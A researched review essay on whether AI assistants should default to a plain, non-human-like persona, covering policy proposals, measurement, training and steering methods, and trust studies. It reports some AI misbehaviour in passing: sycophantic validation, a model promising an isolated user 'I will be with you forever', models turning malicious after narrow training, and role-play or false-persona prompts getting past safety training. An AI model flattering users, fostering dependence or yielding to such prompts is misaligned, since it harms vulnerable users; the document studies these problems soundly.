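# Default personas and opt-in human-likeness in AI assistants

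## What would a less human-like default be?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use such chatbots, according to Pew surveys cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. About 14% of adults use them for companionship or emotional support.

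Every assistant presents a persona, meaning a consistent character, tone and way of describing itself. Users who don't choose one get the default, which on the big general-purpose assistants now tends to be friendly and conversational. One safety proposal would make the default a plain persona that is polite and helpful, says that it is a machine, and claims no feelings or relationship. Human-likeness would become opt-in rather than opt-out, so anyone who wanted it could turn it on, perhaps after reading a warning.

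### What the assistant does and what the user makes of it

The proposal needs to distinguish human-like cues from anthropomorphism, which discussions of "human-like AI" tend to conflate. Human-like cues are features of the assistant. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists nineteen of them, ranging from a realistic voice or a human name to written claims that the assistant is sad to hear the user's news, used to live in Shanghai, or is the user's best friend. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human, and Akbulut and colleagues describe it as largely involuntary.

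A robot vacuum that announces "I'm stuck, please help me" gives a human-like cue, and an owner who feels sorry for it anthropomorphises it. People can anthropomorphise without such a cue, since they also pity silent vacuums. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay on how ChatGPT's makers shape its behaviour, uses the stuck vacuum as an example of how readily people anthropomorphise, and adds that a chatbot differs from a vacuum or a car because it replies.

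Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is a user's belief or feeling that an assistant is dependable, while reliance is acting on its output. A driver who thinks her satnav is accurate trusts it, and she relies on it when she turns left on its instruction. Overreliance means accepting output when it is wrong, as when she follows the satnav down a road that closed last year. She might also rely on a satnav she doesn't trust because she is late. Emotional dependence is a separate problem, in which a user needs the assistant for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user or displaces other relationships. For example, someone might stop ringing friends in the evening because the chatbot is easier company.

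Akbulut and colleagues point out that questionnaires can miss overreliance that users don't notice in themselves, and they recommend observing what people do when making realistic decisions. A study in which people rate a friendly chatbot as trustworthy doesn't show whether they would act on its bad advice.

### The proposal for minors

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, sets out the idea most fully in *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, a brief published in May 2026. The group wants Congress to require every chatbot developer and provider operating in the United States to give users under 18 a "non-personified" setting by default. It argues that minors have less impulse control than adults and find social rewards especially pleasurable, so a companion that is always available and approving can draw them into unhealthy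 attachment and misplaced trust. The group also expects children who use chatbots for homework help to talk to them about other things. It cites an experiment with a digital learning agent in which most of the children's messages were social. More than 40% of those social messages were sexually explicit or flirtatious, or contained swearing or references to drugs or violence.

The setting has four components:

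- **Disclosure.** The chatbot identifies itself, explicitly and consistently, as a non-human automated system.
- **Tone.** It keeps to an informational register, without first-person language of affiliation.
- **Commitments.** It expresses no emotions, forms no bonds and promises no loyalty.
- **Personality.** It omits language that simulates a human personality, closeness or a social relationship.

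The wording is unclear about whether the assistant may say "I". The rule on tone forbids only affiliative uses, which would allow "I can't open that file", but the group's demonstration lists the absence of first-person pronouns as a mark of the plain style. A bigger gap is that none of the four components covers flattery, even though the group blames much of the danger on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and praise them, and its demonstration of the plain style avoids flattery. An assistant could follow the rules by disclosing that it is a machine and claiming no feelings, and still praise every plan a teenager describes.

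An example shows how much the components do cover. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells an assistant that all her friends made the football team but she didn't, and that she doesn't want to go to school tomorrow. A relational assistant might answer, "Oh no, I was really hoping you'd get in! That coach has no idea what he's missing. Ask him what to work on before the next trials, and tell one of your friends how you feel. I'll be right here when you get home, so come and tell me everything." A plain one might answer, "Missing the team when friends made it is a common disappointment, and a hard one. It may help to ask the coach what to work on before the next trials, and to tell one of those friends how the news felt. This is an automated system, so a parent or teacher would be better to talk to about tomorrow."

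Both replies recommend the same two steps, and the plain one still acknowledges that the girl is upset. It leaves out the claim to feel hope, the compliment at the coach's expense and the promise to be waiting. The group modelled its demonstration on the two styles that Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed to adolescents and their parents in *I am here for you*. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a similar workshop exercise. Groups of child-development specialists and industry staff wrote low- and high-intensity answers to a teenager's message, keeping the practical advice the same, and consistently judged the high-intensity versions riskier. This shows what specialists fear, but the exercise did not measure how such answers affect teenagers.

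Under the group's plan, only a verified guardian could change the setting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would test how different kinds of response influence people, and would issue guidance. Under a safe harbour, a company could offer the personified style from the outset if the Federal Trade Commission had found its safety testing robust. The default would then no longer apply to that company, and children's protection would depend on a standard of robustness that the group does not define.

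Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the setting to stay in place because of the default effect, the tendency of people to keep pre-set options. It attributes this effect to cognitive inertia and the impression that a default is the approved choice. The argument fits this design less well than it first appears to, because minors cannot change the setting and only their parents' inertia matters. A parent whose child asks every day for the friendlier version may be less likely to keep the default than someone who never opens a settings menu.

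The plan also relies on tools that the group itself finds insufficient. A month later, in the press release *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST*, MacKenzie complained on the group's behalf that current and proposed safeguards concentrate on age-gating and parental controls and seldom address the design of the model. The non-personified default does address the design, but it works only if the company knows who is under 18 and a parent controls the setting. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a bill with a similar structure, in which family accounts start with safeguards at the most protective setting and parents can adjust them.

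### Altman's switch for adults

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post reproduced by Defector that a coming version of ChatGPT would behave in a very human-like way, or act like a friend, but "only if you want it". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) reports that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, and that Altman conceded many users without such problems now enjoyed it less.

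Under this self-service opt-in, adults can turn on the human-like style without approval from a guardian or regulator. Altman did not deny that some people would be at risk. In a reply quoted in NDTV's *ChatGPT To Turn More Human?* (2025), he observed that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people, and said that OpenAI needed to learn how to protect those in fragile states while leaving other adults a great deal of freedom. Fragile adults would therefore be able to turn on the style like anyone else, and tools that OpenAI would build were meant to protect them. For minors, OpenAI's plan looked more like a conventional protective default. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's statement that it would fall back on the under-18 experience when it could not confirm a user's age.

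Four weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT. The release note, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), calls ChatGPT's most-used model "warmer by default". In one of the note's demonstrations, a user asks for relaxation tips. The older model goes straight to a list, while the new one opens with "I've got you, Ron". Users can choose other styles from a menu, including Efficient (earlier named Robot), which OpenAI describes as concise and plain. A user who does nothing now gets more warmth than before, though OpenAI could fairly answer that acting like a friend remained a choice, since Friendly is a separate item on the menu.

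### Three designs

Three designs are therefore in play, and it is easy to borrow an argument for one and use it for another.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a **plain default locked for minors**, which only a guardian can change.

A **plain default that any adult can change** is the general form of the opt-in idea, and roughly what Altman's wording implied. The outcome depends on the mix of users. Passive users keep whichever setting they are given, so they get the plain persona, while active choosers, who would pick the human-like style whatever the default, turn it on.

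ChatGPT had a **warm default with style settings** after November 2025. Users who don't change the settings get the warm style, and only those who actively want something plainer switch away from it.

Moving from a warm default to a plain one would also change who uses each setting. If lonely users are the most likely to turn on the human-like style, its users will be lonelier on average than when it was the default, even if the style makes nobody lonelier. Anyone comparing users of the two settings has to account for this self-selection.

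Where the setting is placed also matters. According to OpenAI's release note, ChatGPT can offer to update a user's style preferences during a conversation when it detects a request for a certain tone. Far fewer people would probably keep a plain default if the assistant offered to change it this way than if the setting were three menus down.

### From a default to a harm

All three designs act on harm from a distance. For a plain default to protect anyone by making them less inclined to accept bad answers, a chain of effects has to hold:

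default → setting used → perceived human-likeness → trust → reliance → harm

Each link can fail, and because they run in series, a weak one limits everything after it.

Users may not keep the default they are given. Nolan reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users revolted over lost AI friendships and romances, nearly six thousand people signed a petition, and OpenAI brought the older model back. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) also describes users openly rebelling when ChatGPT's personality changes. The episode shows how strongly some people feel, but it is little evidence of how many would change the setting, because six thousand people are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users and those who sign such petitions are, almost by definition, people who make active choices.

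Users who stay with a less human-like assistant may still see it as a person. Akbulut and colleagues regard natural language itself as an anthropomorphic cue, and they cite experiments from the 1990s in which people applied politeness norms and gender stereotypes to computers they knew were machines. Neugnot-Cerioli expects adolescents to relate to chatbots socially whether or not developers intend it, but also says that adjustable cues strengthen or weaken this tendency.

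Perceived human-likeness need not raise trust. People trust calculators, and some very human-like robots repel them. Akbulut and colleagues note that in healthcare, a human-like robot can make patients feel ashamed and reluctant to share information. Akbulut and colleagues also name emotional attachment, alongside trust, as a mechanism of harm, so a user who doesn't trust a chatbot's answers could still become emotionally dependent on it.

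Trust may then fail to change behaviour, as with the late driver and her satnav. Most reliance does no harm, since it means accepting a correct answer, which is why people ask. The evidence for the last step is thin. JCOTS found little scientific support for the claim that chatbots' design features generally cause emotional harm, although it judged the correlations and the worst individual cases serious enough to recommend legislation.

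A plain setting might even do some harm. WisPolitics reported in February 2026 on an opinion paper by a University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee researcher and a colleague, who argue that reminding people that a chatbot is not human can deepen distress in those who are already isolated. They did not test this in a trial. If they are right, disclosure, which looks like the most harmless part of the proposal, could hurt the users whom a protective default should help most.

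## Can developers make an assistant seem less human?

Developers can only make a plain persona the default if they can produce one and maintain it. Changing an assistant's wording is fairly easy, since a page of instructions will remove nearly every "I" and "happy to help" from its answers, at least when the subject is code. Keeping the assistant plain through a long conversation with a distressed user is harder, and some kinds of human-likeness may be impossible to train away.

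### Cues that readers notice

In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) showed 350 people in the United States a total of 700 chatbot answers, with two people judging each. Participants marked whatever seemed human-like, then rewrote the answer to make it less so. At least one of the two participants found something human-like in about 80% of the answers. Most of the cues fell into five groups.

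| What the answer suggests | Answers marked by at least one reader | Typical edits |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings or opinions | 46% | Cut opinions, moral judgements and direct advice |
| Social skills | 42% | Cut greetings, apologies, sympathy and questions about the user's views |
| Thinking | 40% | Cut "I think", guesses and explanations nobody asked for |
| A sense of self | 38% | Cut "I", "my" and any "we" that includes humans |
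| A body | 18% | Replace claims of physical experience with a statement that AI has none |

Some of these edits would do more harm than good. Several participants would have deleted the direct advice from the plain reply to the girl who missed the football team, though that advice was the useful part of the reply.

Cheng and colleagues used the rewrites and earlier research to compile an inventory of 28 kinds of edit that people try. Whether the edits work is mostly unknown, since only five of the eleven earlier papers that proposed such changes had tested them. Some clearly backfire. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been a "young AI", which still implies that it had a childhood. Expressions of doubt are also difficult. Many readers thought "maybe" sounded human and removed it, while others added it where an answer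 was overconfident. If an assistant is unsure when a train leaves, removing "maybe" makes its answer sound more like a machine's but also makes it more misleading.

No single cue accounts for all of an assistant's apparent humanness. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), which examined how models answer people seeking moral advice, rated GPT-4.1 Mini's language the most human-like of the models it compared, even though that model referred to itself less often than others did. Forbidding the model to say "I" would therefore have left much of its human-like language in place.

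### Measuring human-likeness

Developers need a way to check whether an assistant has become plainer, but there is no standard test. One of the more thorough attempts is Google DeepMind's AnthroBench, described in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had one language model play a user and talk to an assistant for five turns. Three other models then checked each reply for thirteen behaviours, such as claiming a childhood or expressing empathy, and the researchers counted first-person pronouns as a fourteenth. They ran 960 of these conversations with each of four assistants from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

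All four assistants had similar profiles. First-person pronouns and validation (affirming what the user feels or believes) were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every assistant's messages. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers already train assistants not to mention a family or a childhood, while encouraging friendliness. If so, much of the remaining human-likeness is there because companies want it. Because validation is so common, the lack of a rule on flattery is a serious gap in the proposal for minors.

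For nine of the fourteen behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the assistant's opening reply, and one human-like reply made another more likely. A regulator who tested only opening replies could therefore pass an assistant that acts human-like later in the conversation.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measure tone instead of listing behaviours. They use an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said":

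HumT(text) = log [ (P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) / P("It said" + text) ]

"Hello!" scores above zero, because it comes from people more often than from things, and computer code scores below zero. The measure picks up combinations of cues that a word list would miss. But it covers only tone, so a flat sentence promising lifelong loyalty might score low.

The team applied this measure to more than 400,000 examples from collections in which people had compared chatbot answers. People preferred the less human-like answers, but the gap was small, at most about 4% in any collection. For greetings, they preferred the more human-like answers, though that difference was not statistically significant. The finding undercuts the assumption that users want as much warmth as possible. But someone comparing two answers about a server configuration may not want the same things as someone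 who talks to a chatbot every night, and people may have preferred the plainer answers because they got to the point sooner.

### Instructions and presets

The easiest way to make an assistant seem less human is with a system prompt, standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, Miller (2026) wrote one with seven rules that ban the first person, displays of emotion, vague hedging, stated preferences, references back to earlier remarks, chatty framing and social niceties. Under these rules, "Unfortunately, the test fails" becomes "The test fails".

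Miller gave Claude Sonnet 4 thirty programming tasks and held 390 two-turn conversations with the rules and 390 without. With the rules, human-like markers fell from 1,233 to 33, and the first-person markers among them fell from 735 to one. The answers were also 49% shorter. Miller did not check whether the omitted text contained anything useful, or whether programmers would examine plainer output more carefully. Two-turn conversations about code are also among the easiest tests of a plain persona.

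A style preset such as ChatGPT's Efficient offers consumers the same idea, but OpenAI describes only its tone and length, and doesn't rule out the assistant claiming to have feelings.

Both methods work poorly when a user pushes back. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) reports that models produce pervasive human-like language alongside disclaimers that they are machines, and that requests to play a role were particularly effective at getting past the disclaimers.

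### Retraining and steering

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on selected examples. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 500 pairs of answers to favour the less human-like answer in each pair, which people had also preferred. Its tone became measurably less human-like. In a small test on 500 prompts, annotators preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some liked the original for being friendly, while others found the fine-tuned version clearer or disliked an AI implying that it was sorry.

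The retrained model also did better on standard tests of reasoning and safety, but worse on a test of chat. The reasoning gain may not reflect better reasoning. In one set of mathematics questions, "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that had only learned to prefer answers without "I" would have scored higher.

Training can have side effects that a style test would miss. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) asked five small open models questions such as whether they feared death. They rewarded human-like answers in one version of each model and penalised them in the other. On tests, the human-like versions were less sycophantic but also less truthful. A company that trained its assistant to seem less human might therefore make it more truthful but more sycophantic. This is weak evidence about commercial assistants,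 since the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. The researchers also compared the two versions with each other, not with the original model, so it isn't clear which direction of training caused the differences.

Developers can also intervene while a model is running by changing its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce. Adding a chosen pattern to these numbers, known as activation steering, can shift the output towards a trait. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a way to adjust tone more finely than prompts allow. Steering can also cause unintended changes. In an example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), a Gemma model was asked whether it would call itself organised. It said that it had no personal preferences, but the steered version described itself as organised.

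### The persona selection model

These methods all start from a model that has learned from human writing, and three Anthropic researchers argue that this limits how far the methods can go. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Representing what a character in a story wants and believes helps the model predict what that character will say, so it learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers reward some answers over others, which selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Users are then talking to something like a character in a story, built largely from human examples.

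One piece of evidence is that models behave in ways nobody seems to have asked for. Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests, though Marks and colleagues know of nothing in the models' training that directly rewards this. A Claude model running a vending machine told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Narrow training can also change a model's whole character. Models trained to write insecure code have then expressed a wish to harm people, as if they had learned that the Assistant was a malicious person.

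In a shorter account, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says that it "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". This concerns the Assistant's underlying psychology more than its manners, so it doesn't rule out a plain default. Anthropic also says there that it trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, which it could presumably do less. *HumT DumT* found that chatbot answers were more human-like in tone than ordinary web text, and Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky attribute the difference to post-training. Pretraining may explain why an assistant sounds frustrated when its code won't run, but a phrase like "Happy to help!" looks much more like its developers' choice.

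Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains, or whether it will still hold as companies do more post-training. In the LessWrong comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that "astonishingly human-like" is an overstatement, because no human programmer writes an entire file in one pass without tiring, or starts every session with no memory of the last.

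If the theory is roughly right, though, it matters how a developer removes claims of feeling. Training a model to deny having emotions might teach it that the Assistant is hiding them, and a character that hides its feelings may be dishonest about other things too. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers suggest that representations of emotion learned in pretraining could help guide an assistant's behaviour, much as emotions help people regulate theirs. Marks and colleagues consider several alternatives to denial, including a stock reply that it is unclear whether AI systems have emotions, but don't settle on one.

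### Drift in long conversations

A model may not stay in the character that post-training selects. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual Assistant. The researchers could therefore draw a line through the activations, with the Assistant near one end and characters such as bards and hermits towards the other, and track a model's position on it during a conversation.

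They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to fifteen turns. The assistants stayed close to their usual character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message was a good predictor of how close the assistant was to its usual character, so an emotional disclosure could shift it even when the user wasn't trying to manipulate it.

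In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and increasingly withdrew from other people. Qwen eventually promised, "I will be with you forever". A plain persona is supposed to exclude such promises, which could do the most damage in conversations like this one. Miller's programming test could not have revealed the problem.

Lu and colleagues reduced the drift with a technique they call activation capping. They choose a floor, τ, for how Assistant-like the activations must be. If h is the model's activations at some layer and v is the direction of the Assistant, the rule is:

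h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The rule changes the model only when it falls below the floor, adding just enough of the Assistant direction to bring it back up. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a false persona to get round safety training. It caused no overall loss on tests of general ability, including one of emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about trauma, the capped Qwen still offered support but steered the user towards other people.

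The study used simulated users and fairly small open models that weren't among the most capable even when it appeared. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, so a company that builds on someone else's model through an ordinary API couldn't use it.

### Does personality keep an assistant safe?

*The Best AI Has a Personality* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that removing the persona could make an assistant more dangerous. No outside filter can anticipate every turn in an open-ended conversation, so the model has to exercise judgement, and a well-made character keeps that judgement consistent. According to the essay, a model without such a character would be less predictable and too eager to please. The essay's main example is Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, whose Socratic character leads it to ask students questions instead of giving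 them homework answers.

This is a good argument against an assistant with no character, but a weaker one against a plain persona, which is itself a character and could be patient and consistent. A tutor can ask a student to try the next step without claiming to be proud of her. The essay credits Khanmigo with keeping students engaged without simulated attachment, which is close to what advocates of a plain persona want.

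The Assistant Axis results mostly support this reply. The traits closest to Gemma's usual Assistant included calm, methodical and conscientious, none of which requires a claim to feel anything. Promises of companionship appeared in Qwen's output as it moved away from its Assistant character, and they stopped when it was held close to that character.

Trying to make an assistant robotic might move it away from the Assistant persona. When Lu and colleagues pushed models that had not yet been post-trained towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. That end seems to correspond to a helpful professional. Fictional robots are often less pleasant, and Marks and colleagues worry about assistants that take after HAL 9000 or the Terminator. A developer would probably do better to describe a reserved, courteous expert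 who truthfully says it is an AI than to tell the model to act like a machine.

No study in this literature has tested the reply directly by taking one capable assistant, removing only its claims of feeling and promises of attachment, and measuring its safety through long conversations with distressed people. Ishikawa and colleagues' sycophancy result is a reason not to assume that the modified assistant would do well in such a test. The Foundation for American Innovation also concedes that personas erode in long conversations, and a plain persona would need as much protection from this as a warm one.

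### A workable plain persona

Disclosure is the easiest to build of the four components that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, because the statement is true and short. An informational tone is also feasible, and instructions alone can achieve most of it. Preventing claims of feeling and promises of loyalty looks feasible in short exchanges. Long emotional conversations would need targeted training or monitoring, and it would be safer for the model to leave feelings unmentioned than to be trained to deny them. The ban on anything that simulates a personality should be dropped or narrowed, since every assistant will have some character and a badly chosen one could be worse than a warm one. The proposal also needs a separate rule for flattery.

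Even an assistant that met all of this would still seem human to many of its users. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people anthropomorphised systems with no obvious human-like cues. The best measurement of how much it helps to reduce human-like behaviour comes from an experiment that Ibrahim and colleagues ran to check AnthroBench. They assigned 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro prompted to show either many human-like behaviours or few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the first version 4 on average and the second 3.25, which is still above the midpoint. Replacing an ordinary assistant with a plain one would probably make less difference, because the first version was prompted to be much more human-like than Gemini normally is.

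## Does a human-like style make people trust and rely on an assistant more?

Making an assistant plainer protects people from its mistakes only if they then trust it less or check it more. Much writing on AI safety assumes they would. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that fluent, attentive and apparently caring replies trigger the mental shortcuts people use to judge each other, so chatbots gain trust they haven't earned through accuracy. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson.

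Experiments only partly support the position paper. A human-like style changes how people see a chatbot, but in the largest experiment it had almost no average effect on trust. The evidence that the style makes people accept more wrong answers comes mainly from one fairly small study.

### Trust

People who find ChatGPT human-like also tend to trust it. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans who used Google every day, of whom 113 also used ChatGPT every day and 60 used it less often. On five-point scales, the daily ChatGPT users rated it 3.97 for human-likeness and 4.30 for trustworthiness, while the less frequent users rated it 3.03 and 3.47. The daily ChatGPT users were also more willing to say they would choose it over Google for its human-likeness, even at the risk of incorrect information.

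The survey does not show what causes what. People who use ChatGPT every day may trust it because it is useful, and see it as human-like because they talk to it so much. Testing whether style itself produces trust requires an experiment that varies the style.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects in their own languages. The most human-like version of the chatbot had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, varied its response times, expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a factual tone. Two more versions mixed these features.

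Participants rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. They then played a trust game, in which a player decides how much of a stake to hand to a partner who may or may not give something back. People entrusted almost the same number of points to the most and least human-like chatbots, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out any effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly either. People did send the human-like chatbot more messages, so the style affected their behaviour in that respect.

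Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the human-like version seemed no more competent or intelligent. That is plausible, but the trust game measures whether people expect a partner to treat them well, not whether they would believe a chatbot about a drug dose. The conversations were also short and avoided sensitive subjects, and safeguards against deception limited how human the chatbot could claim to be. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of a friendly tone in casual chat, but weaker evidence about the effects of a chatbot's claims of love or its advice in a crisis.

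The effect may also differ between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised self-reported trust, while in Japan a chatbot with human-like design features but a factual manner lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that governance should take account of culture. But each country had only about 100 people per version, and the team estimated 108 country-level effects (three versions, six outcomes and six countries). About five of those would look significant by chance alone. The Brazilian and Japanese results are worth testing in larger studies there, but they are too weak to justify different defaults in the two countries.

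Comparisons with real people also suggest that human-likeness adds little trust by itself. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies comparing how people respond to artificial agents and to humans who perform equally well. They found no significant difference in trust as measured by either behaviour or ratings, though the evidence for no difference was strong for behaviour and ambiguous for ratings, which varied widely between studies. If people trust a human partner no more than an equally capable machine, a human name and some emojis probably wouldn't make much difference. However, the human partners in such studies are often strangers, and a chatbot can be far warmer than a stranger.

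### When warmth puts people off

Some human-like behaviour lowers trust, at least among onlookers. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot had instructions to show one of thirteen companion-like behaviours, ranging from validating the user's feelings to claiming emotions or calling the user "my darling", while a control chatbot had no such instructions. The researchers showed the conversations to 628 people in the United States, and then to 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria.

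Companion-like behaviour slightly reduced cognitive trust, defined as a person's willingness to rely on the chatbot for information. The estimated effect was −0.13 in the American study and −0.04 in the larger one. Affective trust, a person's willingness to confide in the chatbot, also fell slightly, but significantly only in the larger study. The chatbot's claims to have a relationship with the user reduced trust most consistently.

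Women in the American study rated companion-like chatbots lower than the control for liking, human-likeness and both kinds of trust, while men's ratings did not differ significantly. When Anthis and colleagues compared men and women directly, they found a significant difference in liking and perceived human-likeness, but reported none in trust. Older participants also reacted more negatively than younger ones. This conflicts with the idea that older people are easily won over by a friendly chatbot, though the participants were rating someone else's chatbot.

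The study's main limitation is that participants read strangers' conversations. Someone who reads "my darling" in a stranger's conversation may find it creepy or insincere, while a lonely person who has chosen a companion chatbot may welcome it. An automated check also found validation in 57% of the conversations where the chatbot's instructions hadn't asked for it, so the study mostly compares unusually companion-like chatbots with ordinary ones rather than plain ones.

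In the American study, a chatbot that mentioned being an AI also received lower ratings for liking and cognitive trust than the control. A plain default persona could therefore raise or lower trust overall, because it removes the claims of affection that put readers off but adds a disclosure that also put them off.

Learning about chatbots in general may help people rely on them more selectively. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led viewers to attribute more mental abilities to the models, such as having intentions. In a second study with 604 people, those who watched the machine video became less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. This is more useful than a general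 loss of trust, because it reduces reliance when people can see a reason for doubt. But the video explained how the models produce text and lasted up to five minutes, so a one-line statement that the assistant is a machine may not have the same effect.

### Accepting wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is the most direct test of whether warmth increases overreliance. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions, each with four possible answers and a chatbot's suggestion. Every participant received three right suggestions and three wrong ones. The researchers needed questions that a chatbot could plausibly get wrong, but current models correctly answered most of the ones that earlier models got wrong, so they wrote five of the six themselves.

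One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which killed people in Nepal and northern India. The chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which kills far more people by spreading disease but is neither a single animal nor a man-eater.

The researchers assigned each participant to a neutral or a warm chatbot, both built on GPT-4.1. They rewrote the neutral answers to make the warm ones, keeping the facts and suggestions the same. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the subject further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a web search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards whether they had checked the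 answers.

Participants rated the warm chatbot warmer than the neutral one, with averages of 5.66 and 4.78, but the neutral one also scored above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment therefore compared a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one, and neither had the full set of features that advocates of a plain persona propose.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version (a difference of 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030).

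### What 0.72 means

Log-odds are a way of expressing probabilities that suits statistical models but means little to most readers. If p is the probability that someone agrees with the chatbot, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the conversion back is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The model's starting value, or intercept, for agreement with wrong answers is −0.60. It describes people with the neutral chatbot, and adding 0.72 gives the value for the warm one:

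- **Neutral chatbot:** log-odds of −0.60, or a probability of about 35%.
- **Warm chatbot:** log-odds of −0.60 + 0.72 = 0.12, or a probability of about 53%.

On this estimate, warmth made an average participant 18 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer. An "average" participant has average trust, confidence and other measured traits, has no unusual tendency to agree or disagree, and is answering a typical question. The estimate also assumes that the chatbot got the participant's first question wrong, although changing that assumption makes little difference.

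The increase across a whole group would be smaller because many participants were near one extreme or the other. An increase of 0.72 in log-odds moves someone from 35% to 53%, but moves someone who already agrees 90% of the time only to about 95%. Averaged over the model's estimated variation between people and between questions, agreement rises by roughly 13 points, from 39% to 52%. Also allowing for measured differences, such as how much people trust chatbots, reduces the increase to about 10 points.

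The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 1.37. With the intercept held at −0.60, that interval puts the warm figure between 37% and 68%, an increase of 2 to 33 points.

The same conversion works for the study's other results:

| What participants did | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot | Warmth effect (log-odds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong suggestion | 35% | 53% | 0.72 | .030 |
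| Found the right answer despite a wrong suggestion | 15% | 12% | −0.29 | .347 |
| Agreed with a right suggestion | 75% | 85% | 0.66 | .057 |

Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, even though people followed more of its bad suggestions. Each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the mosquito could still choose another wrong animal. Much of the extra agreement may therefore have come from people who would have been wrong anyway. If so, the warm chatbot more often changed which wrong answer people chose than led them away from the right one.

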